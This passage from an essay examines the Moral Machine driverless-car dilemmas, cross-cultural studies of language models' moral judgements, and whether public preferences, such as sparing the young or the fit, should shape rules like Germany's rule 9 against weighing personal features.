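A mismatch can come from the training text, later tuning on human labels or the prompt. These designs can isolate only the effect of the prompt, because researchers can change it without changing the model. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in English and in Chinese translation. On posts where Reddit users had blamed the writer, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 blamed the writer less often in Chinese, with drops of over 20%, while Claude 4.0 Sonnet hardly changed. DeepSeek R1 produced the translation, which may have softened the posts. The study had no verdicts from Chinese people, so we cannot say whether the models' English or Chinese judgements were closer to Chinese opinion.

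Most of the other tests change language and country together. Eriksson and colleagues separated them by asking models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The answers varied more between countries than they did with English prompts, but the extra variation improved accuracy in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide another check because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

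*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about training text. It compared models' moral ratings in nine languages. If models had absorbed from each language how its speakers experience their institutions, their ratings should have differed more between languages on stories that depend on institutions than on other stories, but they did not. However, the study had only 15 stories of the first kind and nine of the second, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and tuning could also have removed it.

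Tuning affects whether a model answers. Llama 2 refused all the prompts from Vida and colleagues, who attribute this to its safety measures. Jin and colleagues altered four open models to refuse less and found that the models' answers became more human-like. This suggests that tuning contributes to the mismatch with human answers, but the altered models also answered cases that the originals had refused, so the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable.

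Researchers could isolate the effect of tuning by tuning one copy of a model on German labels and another on Japanese labels for the same dilemmas, then asking both copies the same questions. Comparing a model before and after tuning would also help, though Takemoto mostly avoided untuned models because they often give unreliable answers to conversational prompts. Isolating the effect of the training text would be harder, because it would require training otherwise identical models on different texts.

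### Whether matching people's answers is success

To match Japan's visitors exactly, a model would have to save the larger group in about 69% of cases and the smaller group in 31%. A model that always saved the larger group would score worse, even though most Japanese visitors preferred that choice. The 69% reflects disagreement among many people, and it is not obvious that one machine should reproduce it by behaving inconsistently. Ng and Kasneci reasonably count complete consistency as a risk because it leaves no room for minority views, but making a robot help the smaller group at random seems an odd way to respect those views.

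Even a perfect match would reproduce only the forced choices of self-selected visitors, not the views of a whole country. Ng and Kasneci also assume that countries keep the same order when the question is who gets help first instead of who dies, which they say they cannot verify.

None of these tests on dilemmas offered equal treatment as an answer. Jin and colleagues found that newer models often decline to answer, especially on sensitive subjects such as gender, and designed their prompts to overcome this. Nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat men and women equally when they had that option. A model that declines to choose between a man and a woman may therefore be closer to public opinion than one that matches the Moral Machine's preference for women, but these tests would count its refusal as missing data.

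In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models could escalate a Moral Machine case instead of deciding it, and they did so 68% to 100% of the time. This suggests that the preferences in the other tests depend heavily on forcing an answer, although escalating is not the same as asking for equal treatment, since somebody else must still decide.

Another approach is to let people in a region judge the model's answers. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) did this with the morals of stories. Readers saw a summary in their own language and picked the better of two morals. Their cultural background had some effect on their choices, but less than how well the moral suited the story. Researchers could use the same method to show Japanese and German respondents a model's decision about two pedestrians, with its reason, and ask whether they would accept it. Respondents could then reject both choices, or reject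 choosing by age at all.

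## Should popular moral judgement guide machines?

Even if a model matched a country's answers perfectly, whether a machine should act on them would remain an open question. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine's design, and other members of its team argue for consulting the public. Their critics often attack a bolder proposal, in which popular answers decide what the machine does.

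### The case for asking the public

One argument for following popular moral judgement is that machines need public acceptance. Driverless cars could prevent many deaths, but only if people buy them and allow them on the road. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues warn in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that public resistance could slow the adoption of beneficial technologies unless we sort out the ethics of machines' decisions. This is a good reason to find out which rules people would refuse to accept, but the Moral Machine did not measure that. A visitor who chose to spare a child may still be willing to ride in a car that ignores age. To test acceptance, researchers would have to describe a car's rule and ask people whether they would buy the car or allow it on the road.

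Experts also disagree. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that ethical theories can give conflicting verdicts. It is also unclear whether engineers, companies, philosophers, standards bodies, politicians, judges or the public should apply them. A German government commission's 2017 code of 20 ethical rules allows programming that reduces the number of injuries but prohibits offsetting victims against one another. In *Behavioral Scientist*, the Moral Machine team calls this an apparent attempt to combine two contradictory opinions and suggests that policymakers could use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker.

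The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) tried to reconcile the two by arguing that a car may minimise the number of victims if this reduces every road user's risk equally, before anyone knows who will be in the accident. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be.

Suppose six people are crossing a road, five together and one alone, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. The car is equally likely to be heading for either group. If it always stays on course, each person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying. If it always saves the larger group, each has a 1 in 6 chance, so all six should prefer that rule. (Someone who usually walks alone should not, which is why the commission required the reduction to be equal.)

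The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. The Moral Machine's answers could not easily settle that disagreement, because in its dilemmas one group is safe unless the car swerves.

The remaining argument is that people whom a machine may harm should have a say. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021) defends public opinion as "precious and indispensable" to debates about AI. The Moral Machine team adds that even well-meaning experts need a way to learn what the public's interest is, and that the usual methods are poor. Telephone polls miss people who don't answer, and official consultations mostly attract people who already follow the subject. A website can reach more people, but it isn't obvious that clicking on an answer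 gives anyone a say. Pedestrians without internet access could not take part, and having a say normally includes hearing the arguments and being able to reply.

These arguments support consulting the public more than obeying it, and the team asks only for consultation. In Behavioral Scientist, its members write that nobody should turn the preferences directly into policy or give them to engineers to code into cars. They say the answers "may qualitatively inform" policymakers, who can reject them but should then be ready to explain why. The original Moral Machine article similarly advised policymakers to be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of cultural differences (quoted in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*).

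### Preferences, prejudice and majorities

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that facts about what people value cannot by themselves show what is right. "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical" is a bad argument, and "most people would spare the young, so a car should" has the same form. The second argument would be valid with the added premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. The law professor James Grimmelmann, quoted in Big Think, similarly thinks that crowdsourcing makes a machine only as ethical as the crowd.

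A defender of using popular moral judgement can use a weaker premise: when reasonable people disagree about a public rule, whoever makes the rule should give some weight to what the people living under it want. This premise is a moral claim about government, so the argument no longer draws a moral conclusion from facts alone. The premise also doesn't imply that the majority is right.

Paulo and colleagues add that some philosophers test theories of justice partly against everyday beliefs, and that public preferences would be easier to take into account if moral truth depended on a group's beliefs and traditions. Relying on such relativism seems risky, because an average of clicks from one country is not a tradition, and someone would still have to decide which group's beliefs count.

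In an attack on the Moral Machine that Paulo and colleagues answer, the philosopher John Harris complains that the site collects instant, uninformed preferences and so fails to distinguish moral judgements from prejudices. Users' preference for sparing executives over homeless people seems to support him, since they tended to favour equal treatment when they could state a view directly. But the same example suggests the reply that researchers can ask people to reconsider, give them arguments on both sides, and see which preferences they keep.

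Paulo and colleagues also question whether experts make better moral judgements than the public. Researchers have not yet found that philosophical training, at any level, makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the wording and order of the questions. This is a reason to distrust philosophers' snap reactions, but not their arguments, which anyone can check.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker warn of a related confusion. Researchers who infer people's priorities from their choices call the resulting numbers "utilities", which may suggest that a car maximising them would be following utilitarian ethics. But utilitarians count something they regard as valuable in itself, such as happiness, while the survey numbers only measure what respondents prefer, for whatever reason. For example, if a thousand respondents mildly disliked large bodies, their answers would count against saving a large man,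 even though they would lose nothing if he lived.

Majorities can also endorse discrimination, and averaging tends to leave minorities with less than their share of influence. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly. They think a majority's judgement should be decisive in public morality unless it is directed against a specifiable minority. Old people, large people and homeless people are minorities in most countries, so this exception would rule out voting on age, fitness and status. It would leave mainly features of the situation, such as the number of lives and the traffic signal.

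The preference for sparing the young is less clearly oppressive than the preference for sparing the fit, because older Moral Machine respondents shared it even though it disadvantages them. We don't know whether large respondents shared the preference for the fit, because the published analysis did not compare respondents by body size.

### Unrealistic cases

Critics also say that dilemmas like the Moral Machine's are too artificial to be informative, because the outcomes are certain and respondents know only a few facts about each person. Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers learn more from comparing people's reactions to two cases that differ in one respect than from their reaction to a single strange case. AMCEs are contrasts of roughly this kind, so the reply works fairly well for the direction of a preference but less well for its strength. A real car's software might estimate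 a 60% chance that a pedestrian is old and a 30% chance that swerving would kill someone, and no Moral Machine answer shows how people would weigh such odds.

The German commission thought realism was a deeper problem. Under its rule 8, engineers cannot program genuine choices between lives in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because these choices depend on the actual situation. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. Paulo and colleagues respond that self-driving cars are different because their makers can decide in advance. Refusing to do so might keep the law blameless, but only by letting people die whom a car could have saved.

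Chan and colleagues surveyed the public about a more ordinary choice. A car's vision software gives probabilities for what is in front of the camera, and someone has to decide how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the software gives a 60% chance that a patch of the image is street and a 40% chance that it is a dog, and mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse. The expected costs are:

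Treat it as street: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

Treat it as a dog: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The car should therefore treat it as a dog, even though it is more likely to be street. Standard software counts every mistake as equally bad, which is also a moral choice, and an odd one when the mistake is overlooking a person.

Between June 2019 and November 2020, participants made 5,045 proposals about how serious such mistakes are. Answers differed between men and women, and between people who took a passenger's perspective and people who took the perspective of someone outside the car. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software would detect pedestrians close to the car. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using these answers in real cars. But choices of this kind matter on every journey, so doubts about trolley-style dilemmas do not justify leaving the public out altogether.

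### Rule 9 on age and body shape

Rule 9 of the German code is a useful test because it conflicts with popular answers. In unavoidable accidents, it strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Body shape presumably falls under physical constitution.

This part of the rule has since become law. Under Germany's amended Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), if a driverless car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The European Union adopted nearly the same wording in its 2022 requirements for fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex).

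There is a substantial case for relaxing the equal-treatment rule to favour the young. Moral Machine visitors tended to favour the young in every country analysed, and some supporters of equal treatment seem to change their minds once they learn what the car would do.

Everyone gets a turn at being young, which is a better reason to spare the young first than the number of years they have left. Counting the years left would also support sparing women over men and the rich over the poor, because they live longer on average. The better reason doesn't justify those distinctions. Over a whole life, a rule that favours children over the old treats people alike, and someone who might face the emergency at either 8 or 80 could sensibly choose it. But people who are already old when the rule begins would be put at greater risk without ever having had its protection.

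Sparing the young also fails the commission's test of equal risk. In the example with six pedestrians, saving the larger group reduces the expected number of deaths from three to one. But when a car must hit either a child or an old man, one person dies either way, and a rule that favours the child only moves the risk from the child to the old man.

Public support for an exception is also unstable, because it seems to depend heavily on how researchers describe equal treatment. Rule 9 should therefore probably keep its ban on considering age, at least for now. Regulators can protect children without ranking victims, for example by requiring cars to slow down near schools. If a legislature wanted to go further, a narrow exception for children would be easier to defend than a general preference for the younger person, which would make a car spare a man of 45 rather than a man of 50.

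The case for following popular preference on body shape is very weak. Worldwide, Moral Machine visitors spared the fit in only about 58% of cases, and most people in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to ignore fitness. Everyone is young at some point, so favouring the young benefits each person in turn, but favouring the fit does not. To justify the preference on health grounds, a car would have to guess how long a stranger has left to live from their body shape.

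But the prohibition shouldn't depend on these numbers. Suppose 95% of a country's people wanted cars to spare the fit, even after careful reflection. Large pedestrians would then need the rule even more, because they could not hope to win a vote. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving cites a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court against sacrificing innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The commission admits that this position is controversial among lawyers and ethicists, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to protect large pedestrians whatever a survey finds. In a country where most people opposed the rule, a survey would mainly be useful for judging how much the government had to explain.

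### Three policies for regions that disagree

The Moral Machine team suggests in Behavioral Scientist that governments in Eastern countries may want to revisit European guidelines before adopting them, and should first survey representative samples of their own people. Governments could respond to regional differences by using one rule everywhere, following local opinion, or allowing rules to vary locally as long as they respect a fixed set of rights.

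Two invented regions show how these policies differ. In region X, 20% of respondents give equality as a reason for their verdicts, compared with 50% elsewhere. In region Y, respondents spare fit people over large people in 65% of cases, compared with 55% elsewhere.

If rule 9 applies everywhere, it overrides the majority in Y whenever body shape is the only difference between two pedestrians. In X, the rule may not conflict with the majority view. People who rarely mention equality could want the same policy for another reason, such as believing that nobody has a right to choose who dies.

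The European Union already has a single rule. The same prohibition applies in Germany as in France and Hungary, which are in the Moral Machine's Southern cluster, where the preference for sparing fit characters was strongest. EU law has some authority in all these countries because they share an elected European Parliament and common courts. A Japanese or Indonesian regulator who copied the text would need a domestic source of authority for it.

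If cars follow local opinion instead, those in Y will always hit and kill the large pedestrian when nothing else separates the two, even though respondents split only 65–35. In X, this policy gives engineers no clear instruction, and an engineer who took the low figure as permission to discriminate would be guessing. Large people in Y are also part of the community, so following local opinion may not respect everyone in it.

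Under the remaining policy, no car anywhere may consider personal features, but each region can settle other questions, such as how much the number of lives matters, whether pedestrians who cross legally have priority, and what a car does when no other rule decides the case. In that last situation, Region X might have the car stay on course, while another region might prefer a random draw. In Y, large pedestrians would still be protected, and the public would have a say over the other questions. Policies could still differ between regions, since countries vary considerably in how strongly their respondents prefer to save more lives.

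This seems the best of the three policies, though it has weaknesses. A rule that looks neutral can harm a particular group. If poor districts have few marked crossings, for example, giving priority to lawful pedestrians will put poor people at greater risk. Someone must also decide which rights are fixed. Most people would probably include protection from racial discrimination, but people in a region that strongly favours children might argue that rules about age should be decided locally.

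### Hybrid proposals and who chooses the principles

Some researchers want to apply a similar idea to training. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues distinguish top-down methods, which start from principles, from bottom-up methods, which start from people's judgements. In a hybrid, developers train a model on people's judgements but use principles to limit what it learns from them.

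A developer training a self-driving car's model on crowd-sourced moral judgements might first delete body shape from the data, but this may not remove a preference for fit people over large people. If the large characters in the scenes tend to walk slowly, the model can learn to sacrifice slow walkers and so still favour fit people. The developer could test whether the model's decision stays the same when only a pedestrian's body shape changes, but a model that relies on walking speed would pass. The developer would also need to compare how often large and fit people survive across many scenes.

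Kim, Donaldson and Hooker think that principles should do more than set limits, because whatever the model learns within the limits still comes from what people happen to prefer. They want principles to supply the moral content and observation to supply the facts needed to apply them. For example, a principle might forbid a car to mislead pedestrians. Flashing headlights may mean "go ahead" in one country and "get out of the way" in another, so engineers would have to observe how local drivers use them. The cars would then behave differently in the two countries while following the same principle.

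Their criticism is fair if a developer claims that the learned choices are morally right. It is weaker if every remaining option is permissible and a region only needs to pick one, as legislators choose among the laws their constitution allows.

On either approach, someone has to choose the principles. Germany's transport minister appointed the 14 members of the commission that wrote rule 9, including its chair, a former constitutional judge. The other members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, an auxiliary bishop, the heads of an automobile club and a consumer federation, and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Two carmakers therefore helped write the ethical rules for their own products. Nobody on the published list represented an organisation of old or disabled people. The German parliament later gave the ban on weighing personal features democratic backing,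 which the commission could not provide.

Principles, like labels, can have a regional slant. Clausen and colleagues note that the most common theories in the 45 moral datasets they surveyed reflect a largely Western tradition. Eight of the datasets specify no theory, and nine more name one without defining it. A developer who uses Western principles to filter labels from Japanese annotators might remove a prejudice, but might also remove a value, such as respect for older people.

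If the principles were put to a vote, a majority that wants cars to spare the fit could also drop the principle that protects large people. Constitutions reduce this danger by making rights slow and difficult to change and by letting courts enforce them, while still leaving the public a way to amend them. A government could similarly ask a representative assembly of citizens, including old, disabled and large people, to propose principles for machines, and then ask parliament to enact them. To make members consider everyone's risk, the organisers could ask them to choose as if they did not know which pedestrian they would be.
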